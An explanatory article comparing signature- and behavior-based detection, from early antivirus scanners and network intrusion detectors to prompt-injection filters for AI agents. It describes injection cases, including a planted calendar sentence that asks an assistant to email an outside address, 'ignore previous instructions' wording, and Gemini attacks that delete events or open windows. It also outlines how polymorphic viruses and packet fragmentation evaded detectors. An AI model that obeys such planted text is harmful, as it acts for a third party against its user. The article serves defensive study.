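# Signature-based and behavior-based detection, from antivirus and intrusion detection to prompt-injection filters

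## What detectors examine and how their errors are counted

Security software can recognize attacks through signature-based or behavior-based detection. A signature is a pattern taken from known attacks, such as a byte string or a phrase, whose presence triggers an alarm. Behavior-based detection judges what a program, user or automated agent does, regardless of what its code or input looks like. The first antivirus programs, in the late 1980s, relied on signatures. They scanned files for exact byte sequences that appeared in known viruses, according to course notes from Rutgers University. Intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer or network for break-ins, came to use both methods. Since 2022, developers have also used both to detect prompt injection, an attack in which a piece of text overrides a language model's instructions.

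### One attack, two places to catch it

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated workplace for testing prompt-injection attacks. In one scenario, a fictional office worker named Emma Johnson asks her AI assistant to count her appointments on May 15, 2024, and summarize their descriptions. The assistant finds three calendar entries. The third is an introductory meeting with clients, and its description includes a sentence Emma didn't write, which asks for a short email to an outside Gmail address. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) prints the full exchange.

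A defender can catch a prompt injection in a calendar entry by its wording, using a filter that scans the entry before the assistant reads it and flags the odd sentence. The defender can instead monitor the assistant's actions and catch the attack when an assistant asked to summarize a calendar is about to send an email that nobody requested.

Yu and colleagues tried three wordings of the planted request. One puts "TODO" in front of it, another tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, and the last poses as an important message from Emma, the user. Across all of AgentDojo's tasks, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, with no defense, carried out the attacker's request in 2.2 percent of cases with the first wording, 3.1 percent with the second and 26.5 percent with the fake message from the user. A filter that searched only for the phrase about ignoring instructions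 would therefore have missed the version that worked best. A monitor on outgoing email could have used the same check for all three wordings, because the requested email was the same each time.

### Agents, tools and injected instructions

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model with tools attached, such as a calendar lookup, an email client or a file reader. When the user gives the agent a task, the model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments (for example, the calendar lookup and a date). Ordinary software runs the call and adds the text it returns, called the tool output, to the model's input. The model then either makes another call or answers the user.

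The weakness in that loop is that each tool call depends on earlier tool output. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the second call is C₂ = M(T, C₁, O₁), where T is the user's task, C₁ is the first tool call, O₁ is its output and M is the model. The attacker cannot change T or M, but anyone who can send Emma a meeting invitation controls part of O₁, and the next call depends on O₁ as much as on her request. The model receives both as one stream of text, and language models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data, as Debenedetti and colleagues write.

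In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, usually to override rules that the application's developer set. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants the hostile text in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, email, product review, or calendar entry.

Such attacks also work outside simulations. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent emails and calendar invitations with planted instructions to their own accounts, then asked Google's Gemini assistants everyday questions about their mail and meetings. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, including deleting calendar events, streaming video of the user over Zoom and opening an apartment's windows through its home automation. They told Google in February 2025. Google added classifiers that scan content for injections and required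 extra user confirmation before sensitive actions. These fixes act at the two points where a defender could have stopped Emma's email.

### Two questions inside "signature versus behavior"

The phrase "signature versus behavior" combines two separate choices, what a detector examines and what it compares that with. A detector can examine content, such as the bytes of a file or the words of a calendar entry, or actions, such as the files a program opens or the email an agent sends. It can compare these with a collection of known attacks. It can also compare them with a profile of normal activity, learned by observation, and flag whatever departs from it, which is called anomaly detection. Or it can check them against permission rules, which state in advance what a program or agent may do, and refuse anything else.

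"Behavior" describes the material a detector examines and "signature" describes the standard it compares that material against, so a detector can be both signature-based and behavior-based. Two kinds of material and three standards of comparison give six combinations, and security researchers had built systems for all six long before attackers targeted language models.

| What the detector examines | Compared with known attacks | Compared with a profile of normal activity | Compared with permission rules |
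|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Kumar and Spafford's virus scanner | PAYL | AMNESIA |
| Actions | STAT | Hofmeyr and colleagues' system-call monitor | DPEM |

*A Survey of Malware Detection Techniques* (Idika and Mathur, 2007) describes several detectors, including three that examine different kinds of data. Kumar and Spafford's scanner searches files for patterns from known viruses. PAYL learns how often each byte value occurs in the data that normally reaches a network service, and raises an alarm when new data differs too much from that distribution. AMNESIA protects web applications against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. It uses the application's code to work out which database queries the application can validly form, and blocks the rest.

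The systems in the lower row monitor activity on a running machine. STAT, the clearest example of a signature applied to behavior, compares records of user activity with diagrams that show known break-ins as chains of states and transitions. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that a program makes in normal use, and flagged a process whose sequences differed from these in too many positions. DPEM also reads system calls, but checks them against written policies, which its developers supplied for 15 Unix programs.

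Idika and Mathur classify detectors slightly differently, as static or dynamic. Static detectors use a program's structure to try to reach a verdict before it runs, while dynamic detectors use information from the run itself. By this division, PAYL is dynamic even though it reads the contents of packets. Idika and Mathur also treat permission rules, which they call specifications, as a special type of anomaly detection, since both describe what is valid and flag everything else.

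The last two are worth distinguishing because they fail differently. A learned profile flags any harmless event that never came up during training. A written rule doesn't depend on past traffic, but someone has to specify everything the program may validly do, which Idika and Mathur warn can be intractable even for a moderately complex system. A collection of known attacks seldom flags anything harmless, but it has no entry for a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw not yet publicly known.

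The same grid fits agents, though imperfectly. Most injection filters today are classifiers trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. Nobody writes down a pattern, but the classifiers are still built from known attacks, so they sit closest to the first column. Yu and colleagues apply permission rules to content. Before each tool call, their system has the model state what data it expects and in what format, such as a date as YYYY-MM-DD, and then passes on only data that fits. This is difficult for Emma's request because the descriptions she asked for are free text, and no format rule can keep an attacker's sentence out of free text.

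Monitoring actions also has gaps. Sending an email is legitimate if the user asked for one, so a monitor needs information about the task as well as the action. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17 percent of their test cases, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. Some attacks produce no suspicious action. If a hotel listing contains an instruction to recommend that hotel, the agent searches, reads and answers as usual, but its answer is wrong.

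### Counting misses and false alarms

A detector can miss an attack or flag something harmless, and a fair evaluation must report how often it does each. Suppose a filter inspects 1,000 tool outputs, 400 of which contain an injection. The counts below are invented, but the mix is close to that of a real test set used in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which has 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs from AgentDojo.

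| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, often called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that a filter flags. A filter that flags 300 of 400 attacks has a detection rate of 75 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If it flags 6 of 600 harmless items, that rate is 1 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 300 of 306, or 98 percent. The base rate is the share of all inspected items that are attacks, here 400 of 1,000, or 40 percent.

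The detection rate and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so the proportion of attacks in the test does not affect them. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it falls as attacks become rarer, even if the filter stays the same.

A detection rate also depends on which attacks are included in the denominator. Idika and Mathur report that PAYL detected about 60 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent or lower. The test data held 201 attacks, but only 97 were of a kind that PAYL's method should be able to catch, and it caught 57 of those. Measured against all 201, its detection rate would be 28 percent. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which attacks were counted.

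### Thresholds, and why 1 percent

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The notes from Rutgers University describe antivirus software that adds to a file's score for each suspicious trait it finds and flags the file if the total passes the threshold. A low threshold flags legitimate programs and a high one misses malware, and no setting avoids both errors because harmless and malicious files share traits. For example, many legitimate programs are compressed with a packer, a tool that malware authors also use to disguise their code.

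In the invented example, a lower threshold might raise the number of flagged injections from 300 to 360 and the number of flagged harmless outputs from 6 to 60. The detection rate would rise from 75 to 90 percent, and the false-positive rate from 1 to 10 percent. A developer who reported only the 90 percent detection rate would appear to have a better product than a rival who reported 75 percent, even if both used the same filter at different thresholds. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate and report the detection rate at that rate, as in "75 percent detection at 1 percent false positives".

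They fix it low because a filter in front of an agent screens every tool output, and, as Liu notes, harmless outputs are far more common than injected ones. *PromptShield* (2025) makes the same case with a detector that, at its default threshold, caught 22.8 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of harmless inputs. According to the paper, probably no model provider would be enthusiastic about blocking that much legitimate use.

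Moving the threshold helps only if the scores separate attacks from harmless text. In one of Liu's examples, a banking tool returns a short confirmation that the user's password has changed, and a detector gives it the maximum score of 1.00. Almost any threshold that allows this message will also allow the attacks.

The detection rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate also calls for some caution. Liu sets the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the evaluation, which favors the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. A company would have to choose its threshold before seeing the traffic. One percent of the 585 harmless outputs is also only about six, so a few unusual messages can shift the threshold and the detection rate.

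False alarms affect the user one task at a time, and a task can involve many tool outputs. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of them. If a filter has false-positive rate f and a task produces n harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. The longest tasks in AgentDojo chain up to 18 tool calls, and such a task would have about a 17 percent chance of a false alarm at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Real errors may not be independent, but measurements also show false alarms adding up over a task. One older filter in Liu's comparison flagged 3.5 percent of harmless AgentDojo outputs and so blocked 12.4 percent of the tasks.

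Tests of whole agents usually report the attack success rate instead, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. It differs from the share of attacks that a filter misses because the model ignores many of the injections that reach it, so a weak filter in front of a resistant model can look strong. Tests also need to report how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. When Yu and colleagues put a text classifier in front of gpt-oss-120b, the attack success rate, averaged over runs with and without attacks, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 percent, but the share of tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 61 to 34 percent.

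## Virus signatures and code that changes its appearance (1984–2003)

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, antivirus researchers used signatures to detect viruses, while virus writers kept redesigning their programs to avoid a match. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. The definition covers copies that differ from the original, which later caused most of the difficulty in matching signatures. Carey Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the contest from the defenders' side in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). By November 1996, he had counted more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then a common operating system on personal computers.

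### Finding a fixed string

The earliest viruses inserted the same machine code into every program they infected. A researcher who received a sample looked for a sequence of instructions that occurred in every infected file and was unique to that virus, then added it to the scanner's list. The scanner would miss any copies that lacked the sequence and raise a false alarm on any ordinary program that contained it.

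The first scanners searched every executable file from beginning to end. This was slow, because they had to look for hundreds of signatures in hundreds of kilobytes of code on 4.77-megahertz processors. Researchers noticed that most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could find the great majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file.

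Entry-point scanning narrowed the search further by focusing on a program's entry point, the first instruction that the computer executes, because almost all viruses took control there. Nachenberg illustrates how they did so with a notepad that lists the steps for sending a fax. Line 1 is to insert the document, line 2 is to dial the number, and line 5 ends the task. A virus replaces line 1 with "Skip to step 6", writes its own instructions on lines 6 to 8 and keeps the original first step on line 9. Anyone who follows the list carries out the virus's instructions first and then sends the fax as usual.

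An entry-point scanner starts at line 1 and follows each instruction that transfers control elsewhere until it reaches one that doesn't. It then searches for signatures there. On the infected notepad, it would jump to line 6 and find the virus without reading the rest.

### Encrypted viruses and short signatures

In 1988, Cascade became the first virus to encrypt its own code, according to *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007). An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Most such viruses use a new key for each infection, so the stored body looks different every time.

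Line 6 of the notepad is now an instruction to shift every letter from line 7 onward back by one place in the alphabet. The word "VIRUS" on line 7 appears as "WJSVT". In the next copy, the shift is two and the word appears as "XKTWU". A scanner that searches for "VIRUS" finds neither copy. But line 6 is nearly the same in both, because the reader needs it in plain language to decode the rest.

Scanners therefore began to search for the decryption routine. Most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and Nachenberg writes that many researchers could name the strain by looking at the routine. But a signature taken from so little code is short, so it is more likely to match other code. He separates the resulting errors into false identifications, in which the scanner flags a clean program, and misidentifications, in which it flags an infected program but names the wrong strain.

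A detection rate doesn't show misidentifications, because an infected file counts as detected even if the scanner names the wrong virus. The correct name matters when someone wants to repair the file. A removal program has to know where that strain stored the infected program's original first instruction, and another strain might store it elsewhere. Bassham and Polk (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed the consequences of inaccurate identification: removal software failed, systems showed unexpected side effects, and researchers wasted time telling new copies of old viruses from new viruses.

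Antivirus companies reduced both mistakes with a second check, which became known as x-raying. When a scanner found a questionable decryption routine, it tried to decode the virus's body as if it had been encrypted with one of a few simple methods. In the notepad example, a scanner could easily try all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet and see whether "VIRUS" appears. The check often worked on real viruses because a high percentage of them used weak encryption.

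### Mutation engines

Virus writers next varied the decryption routine. A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine, which writes a new decryption routine for each infection. Beaucamps dates the first polymorphic family to 1990. In the Symantec white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, Nachenberg (1996) writes that two other viruses, Tequila and Maltese Amoeba, caused the first widespread polymorphic infections in 1991.

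In the notepad example, line 6 of one copy might read "shift each letter back by one." In another copy it might read "replace every letter with its predecessor in the alphabet," and a third might spread the same instruction over several lines with a pointless step between them. The three versions have the same effect but share no phrase long enough to identify them, and everything below them is encrypted, so the copies have no fixed string in common from line 6 onward.

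A mutation engine generates routines that look random but all decrypt correctly, so the word "mutation" is slightly misleading. If a virus changed its own instructions at random, most copies would crash the programs that carried them and reveal the infection. Making every routine work is difficult to program, and most engines were far more complex than the viruses they accompanied. Some could produce what Nachenberg describes as billions of billions of billions of routines.

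Few virus writers had to build their own mutation engine. In 1992 a writer known as Dark Avenger distributed one, called the Mutation Engine or MtE, with instructions for adding it to other viruses. By 1996 researchers had identified 50 engines. Polymorphic viruses still made up only about 5 percent of the more than 8,000 known viruses, and Symantec counted 20 in circulation. But two of them, One Half and Natas, ranked among the 20 most common viruses in a 1996 survey.

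At first, researchers wrote a separate program to detect each polymorphic virus by looking for instruction sequences typical of its engine. Writing one could take days or months. Like short signatures, these programs could mistake legitimate code for a virus, because the more complex engines produced routines that resembled legitimate code. They also had difficulty distinguishing viruses that shared an engine.

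Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001), recall tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some MtE-infected files, occasionally as many as 10 percent. They warn that a miss rate of this size can grow until the scanner detects none of the infections on a machine. Each cleanup leaves the missed copies in place, and these can reinfect the restored files. Suppose a virus infects 100 files, never infecting the same file twice, and the scanner has a 10 percent chance of missing each new copy. It misses ten, and the user restores the other 90 files from backups. The ten missed copies infect those 90 files again, and the scanner misses nine of the new infections, leaving 19 undetected. After n rounds, the expected share of files with an undetected infection is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 90 percent after 22 rounds.

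### Running a virus to expose its body

Every polymorphic virus of the time varied its decryption routine from copy to copy but kept the same body underneath, which it had to decrypt before it could do anything else. Generic decryption exploits this. Beaucamps credits Eugene Kaspersky with working out the technique in 1992, and Nachenberg reports that several antivirus companies had adopted it in the two years before his article.

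A generic decryption scanner has three parts. The first is a CPU emulator, software that imitates a processor and its memory so that a program can run without affecting the real machine. The second is an ordinary signature scanner. The third is the emulation control module, which determines how long the emulation runs.

The scanner loads a suspect file into the emulator and starts it at the entry point. If the file carries a polymorphic virus, the decryption routine runs and writes the decoded body into the emulated memory. The signature scanner searches the changed parts of that memory at regular intervals and finds a match once enough of the body has been decoded.

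The scanner works without information about the encryption method because the virus decrypts itself. It can also search the whole virus body instead of 10 to 15 bytes, which reduces false identifications and allows it to identify the exact strain. Nachenberg writes that a researcher could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours.

Generic decryption runs a program only so that any encrypted virus in it will decrypt itself. It then compares the decrypted bytes with those of known viruses, which is the oldest method of virus detection. It doesn't test whether the program's actions are harmful. Idika and Mathur would class this as dynamic detection, even though it matches the program's content.

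Nachenberg's employer sold the technique he described, and neither his article nor the white paper gives measured detection or false-positive rates. However, Perriot writes in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* (2003) that researchers widely regarded this technique, emulating a virus until its constant body is exposed, as the most powerful defense against polymorphism. Perriot also notes the computation it requires.

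### Deciding when to stop

The control module must limit how long it emulates each program, because most files are clean and running them will never reveal a signature. Emulating every program for five minutes would expose almost all polymorphic viruses but make the product too slow to use. A limit of 15 instructions would keep it fast but miss viruses that need longer to decrypt themselves.

Virus writers exploited the limit by filling some decryption routines with "do-nothing" instructions, which use up emulated steps without affecting the result. If the control module stopped during this padding, it would classify an infected file as clean. Nachenberg compares the module's task to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can answer that question. Even after a million harmless instructions, the module can't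 rule out that decryption will begin with the next one.

Some products used heuristics, general rules about suspicious activity, to decide which files to emulate for longer. An ordinary program usually uses the results of its calculations, but a polymorphic virus may perform calculations only to look normal and discard the results. When a scanner detected this, it continued the emulation. Such rules were hard to maintain. According to Nachenberg, rules tuned to 500 viruses might miss ten of them after researchers adjusted the rules to catch five new ones. As virus writers imitated clean programs more closely, the rules could also grow until scanners emulated nearly any program for longer.

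Symantec's Striker system replaced the general rules with a profile for each known polymorphic virus and mutation engine. Suppose virus 1 shows behaviors A, B and C while it decrypts, virus 2 shows A, B and D, and virus 3 shows B, D and E. If a file shows A, Striker rules out virus 3. If the file then shows C, only virus 1 remains. If it shows a behavior that no remaining profile contains, Striker stops and moves to the next file. The profiles are signatures of behavior, and Striker used them to decide how long to wait for a virus to decrypt its body. New profiles didn't affect old ones, so researchers could add them without retesting the whole set. But Striker would have no basis for continuing to examine a virus that had a new engine and no profile.

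Nachenberg also described viruses that an emulator wouldn't expose however long it ran, because the infected program could run differently there than on a user's computer. A virus might decrypt itself only half the time. It might sit in a program that waits for the user to press a key, and an emulator has no user. It might rely on instructions specific to an older processor, and emulating each file on some 20 processor types would make the scanner unusable. Nachenberg expected researchers to write detection programs for such viruses by hand, which is practical only while the viruses are few.

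### Viruses that rewrite the body too

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body for each new copy, so it needs no encryption to look different. Beaucamps dates the first to 1997. Metamorphic viruses lacked the decrypted body that generic decryption was designed to find. According to Ször and Ferrie, the complete decrypted body of a polymorphic virus is in memory at some moment during its run, when a scanner can compare it with a signature, but a complex metamorphic virus has no such moment.

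The number of possible versions of a virus was a poor guide to how hard it was to detect. Ghost, which appeared in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which could be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Ször and Ferrie write that search strings could still detect it, since shuffling moves the subroutines without changing their contents. Regswap, from December 1998, performed the same operations in each copy but used different registers, the small storage locations inside a processor. This changed only some of the bytes, so a signature with wildcards (positions that match any value) could still find it.

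Evol, from July 2000, was harder to detect. It inserted useless instructions among the working ones and changed even the unusual constants that a researcher might have searched for, so wildcard strings based on those constants found nothing after the third generation. Zperm, from the same year, scattered its instructions and connected them with jumps, replaced some with equivalents, and never rebuilt a constant body. Ször and Ferrie conclude that no search string could detect it, either in a file or in memory. A scanner needed an algorithm written for that virus, and if a product couldn't deliver algorithms through its regular updates, its users might wait weeks or months for a new version.

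Bistro, based on Zperm, could also exploit the time limit by placing a block of useless code that ran for millions of iterations in front of its own instructions. It sometimes rewrote part of the infected program too, so nobody could restore the original perfectly even after detecting the virus.

Defenders responded by trying to recover code that stayed the same across copies of a virus. Perriot proposed simplifying suspect code with techniques from optimizing compilers, which turn source code into efficient machine code. Such compilers routinely delete instructions that have no effect and shorten roundabout calculations. If these techniques remove the padding from two copies of a virus, the remaining code may be similar enough for one signature to match both.

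Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, found that metamorphic viruses have another weakness, because they must analyze their own code before rewriting it. Each copy must be able to analyze what the previous one produced, so the virus can't use any disguise that would defeat its own analysis. In principle, a scanner can therefore use the same method to analyze the virus, and apply the virus's rewriting rules in reverse to undo the changes.

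Reverse rewriting works only after researchers have obtained a sample of the virus and extracted its rules, as Lakhotia and colleagues acknowledge. Like a signature scanner, a scanner that used it would miss an entirely new virus. It would still make evasion harder, because a writer whose rules had become known would have to invent others. Metamorphic viruses were already hard to write. Beaucamps noted in 2007 that few viruses used the advanced techniques and that those that did were often buggy and easy to stop.

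### Why no detector can be perfect

Years before most of these viruses existed, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no procedure can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. His proof by contradiction starts by assuming that such a procedure, D, exists. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what the result implies. If D classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D classifies it as not a virus, it infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

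Cohen used a similar construction to show that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are evolved copies of the same virus. Suppose two programs each run the procedure on the pair. If it reports that they are equivalent, one prints a 1 and the other a 0, so they differ. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything, so they behave alike.

The first proof needs a virus with the detector inside it, which a company could arguably prevent by keeping its detector secret. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), Evans gives a proof without this requirement. He takes any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary files so that P itself can't infect anything, and adds a final instruction that infects a file. The combined program is a virus exactly when P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the last instruction. A perfect virus detector could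 therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible.

The proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so one could in theory run a program until a state repeats, but this is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory can hold 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different contents.

The proofs show that every detector that always gives an answer is wrong about at least one program, but they don't show how many programs it gets wrong or whether anyone would encounter them. In practice, Evans writes, vendors balance false alarms that annoy customers against missed viruses.

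Cohen pointed out that for any given virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. His sample virus begins with the line 1234567, and a computer that refuses to run programs with that first line is safe from it. An attacker who learns of the check can change the line to 123456. Cohen also suggested flagging events that are rare in normal use, but foresaw that an attacker who knew the threshold would stay below it.

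Cohen extended the impossibility result to detection by behavior. His definition of a virus includes some legitimate programs, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. Whether a particular use of the compiler spreads something harmful depends on the input, so a detector would have to judge the input by its appearance, which he had already shown to be undecidable.

Evans, by contrast, sees no theoretical reason why a detector that watches a program closely and interrupts harmful actions couldn't be perfect. This is compatible with Cohen's position, which concerns a detector that has to predict what an input will eventually cause. Evans's detector only has to recognize a forbidden action when the program attempts it, but someone has to define those actions precisely enough to stop malicious programs without also stopping useful ones.

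### One virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen's proof starts with a detector and constructs a program that defeats it. The proof doesn't rule out adding a new rule for each such program, but David Chess and Steve White showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that for some viruses this strategy can't produce an error-free detector.

Their virus contains a subroutine that it can replace with any other program from one generation to the next. Each copy runs its subroutine on itself. If the subroutine returns "infected", the copy stops, and otherwise it spreads. For any proposed detector, there is a possible copy of the virus that uses that detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags this copy, the copy never spreads, so the alarm is false. If the detector passes it, the copy spreads, and the detector has missed an infection. Adding a rule produces a new detector, which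 another possible copy contains.

Cohen's remark that some scheme can detect any particular virus is therefore true of a virus with fixed code, but not of this one if "detect" means without any error. A defender who accepts some errors can simply flag every program built on this framework. The false alarms would be programs that stop instead of spreading, which hardly anyone would have a reason to keep.

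### The cost of recognizing a known virus

Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, cites Chess and White's result and then considers a problem closer to the work of a commercial scanner, which looks for viruses of limited length that researchers have already analyzed, on a known type of computer. These restrictions make the problem decidable, so the remaining question is how long a reliable answer takes. A scanner can find a fixed string quickly, because a well-known search algorithm finds a pattern of length M in a file of length N in at most N + M steps.

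Spinellis proved that reliably identifying a virus that mutates is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that none exists. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for at least one combination of values. With N variables there are 2ᴺ combinations.

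Spinellis's proof shows that a fast and reliable virus detector would also solve satisfiability fast. His virus consists of a replication rule, a flag that starts as false and a counter that starts at zero. In each generation, the virus evaluates a Boolean formula, using the counter's binary digits as the values of the variables. If the result is true, it permanently sets the flag to true. It then adds one to the counter. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the generations run as follows.

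| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag passed to the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the virus has tried every combination, and its flag is true because the third one satisfied the formula. Suppose a detector has the original virus and a suspect file with the same rule, a counter of 4 and a true flag, and must decide whether the file is a descendant. The file is a descendant exactly when some combination satisfies the formula, so answering correctly also solves the hard problem of whether the formula can be satisfied.

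Spinellis points out that, in practice, a scanner could flag every file that contains the replication rule, whatever the values of its flag and counter, in time proportional to the file's length. It would wrongly flag some files that could never descend from the original, such as one whose flag is true although no combination satisfies the formula. He expects users to tolerate these errors because ordinary programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus.

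That tolerance depends on how much of a virus remains constant. Spinellis asks whether metamorphic viruses could leave so little to match that scanners would either flag many legitimate files or miss real infections. He adds that some attacks hide code inside data files, so scanners must search far more data, and estimates that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern. His estimate is consistent with random data, in which each pattern would occur about four times, because four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values and the disk has about 18 billion places where a pattern could begin.

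## Intrusion rules, profiles of normal activity and how both were evaded (1987–2007)

Intrusion detectors examine network traffic or records of a computer's activity, rather than files. Some designers described attacks and others described normal activity, and attackers evaded both.

### Denning's profiles and Snort's rules

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, set out a general design for anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that exploiting a system's weakness requires using the system abnormally, so a detector could look for abnormal use without a list of weaknesses. For example, a stranger guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and someone using a stolen account may work at different hours from its owner.

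The model uses audit records, which show who did what to which object, when, what resources the action used and whether an error occurred. The detector calculates measures from these records, such as failed logins per day, and keeps a profile of each. In one of Denning's statistical models, the profile consists of the mean m of past values and their standard deviation s, which indicates how widely they varied. A new value x is abnormal if |x − m| > d × s, where d sets the detector's tolerance.

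Suppose a user mistypes her password twice a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector tolerates values up to d = 4 standard deviations from the mean, it raises an alarm at seven failures. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 1/d² of values lie this far from the mean, so at most 6.25 percent of her ordinary days would cause an alarm. If the values followed a bell curve, the share would be about 1 in 16,000. Both figures assume that her habits stay the same, and a new job or keyboard could change them. A detector can keep updating the profile, but the profile then also absorbs the activity of an intruder who proceeds slowly enough.

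Most commercial network monitors of the 1990s used signatures instead. Snort, an open-source intrusion detector that Martin Roesch released in 1998, has a rule format that shows how such signatures work. A simple rule looks like this:

`alert tcp any any -> 10.1.1.0/24 80 (msg:"PHF probe"; content:"/cgi-bin/phf";)`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| alert | Raise an alarm if the rest of the rule matches |
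| tcp | Examine traffic that uses TCP, the protocol that carries web requests |
| any any | Accept any source address and any source port |
| -> | Examine traffic from the source to the destination |
| 10.1.1.0/24 | Accept any of the 256 destination addresses that begin with 10.1.1 |
| 80 | Accept only destination port 80, the usual port for web servers |
| msg | Use this text in the alarm |
| content | Search the data for this string |

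The script phf came with some early web servers, and attackers could use it to run commands on them. A rule that detects this attack by matching a string needs no training, and its alarm identifies the attack, whereas an alarm from one of Denning's profiles of normal activity shows only that something has changed. But the rule also flags harmless text that contains the string, such as an article about phf uploaded to a website.

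### Different text at the monitor and the target

A content rule works only if the monitor searches the same text that the web server receives. Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) showed that an attacker can often make the two texts differ. Vern Paxson, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described several of the same attacks around the same time.

Computers divide the data they send into packets. The recipient discards damaged packets, puts the others in order and reassembles the data. A network monitor copies the packets as they pass and has to repeat this work, so it must predict what each recipient will do with each packet. Its prediction can be wrong in two ways.

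In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the server discards. The server might receive "phf" while the monitor reconstructs "phxf", and the rule finds no match. In an evasion attack, the server accepts a packet that the monitor discards. The server again receives "phf", but the monitor reconstructs "pf".

Making the monitor stricter about the packets it accepts reduces the risk of insertion but increases the risk of evasion, and making it more lenient does the reverse. To prevent both, the monitor would have to treat every packet exactly as the recipient does.

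Some of the differences come from bugs. A packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, and most computers discard a packet if the checksum is wrong. A monitor that skips this check is vulnerable to insertion, but its developer can add the check.

Other differences remain even if the monitor has no bugs. Each packet carries a counter that every router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. If the monitor and the server are on different parts of the network, a packet can pass the monitor and expire before it reaches the server.

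A network may also divide a packet into smaller pieces, called fragments, which can overlap and contain different data for the same position. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and 4.4BSD sometimes kept the newer data. The same fragments could therefore produce different text on two servers. Ptacek and Newsham call such traffic ambiguous because the monitor needs other information, such as a map of the network or a list of its operating systems, to work out what the recipient received.

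These attacks reach the server in their original form and differ only in the monitor's version, so they don't rely on polymorphism. Better signatures wouldn't help, because the monitor applies them to the wrong text.

### Tests of four commercial systems

Ptacek and Newsham tested RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR, which they describe as four of the most popular network intrusion detection systems. They defined 27 tests, all based on a request for the phf script, and recorded whether each product raised an alarm. They sent the requests to a computer running FreeBSD 2.2. In almost all the tests, a program on that computer printed the data it received, which showed whether a real server would have received the attack.

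All four products detected the request whether it arrived in a single packet or one character at a time. None detected it when the sender had split the packets into fragments, even if the fragments arrived complete and in the right order. An attacker could therefore have hidden any session from all four products by fragmenting every packet.

Four more tests compared how strict the products were. In three, the target discarded the request, so a correct monitor should not have raised an alert. In the fourth, the request arrived in the packet that opens a connection, and the target accepted it.

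| Product | Alarms on requests that the target discarded | Alarm on the request in the opening packet |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| NetRanger | 1 of 2 | No |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 3 | No |
| NFR | 3 of 3 | Yes |

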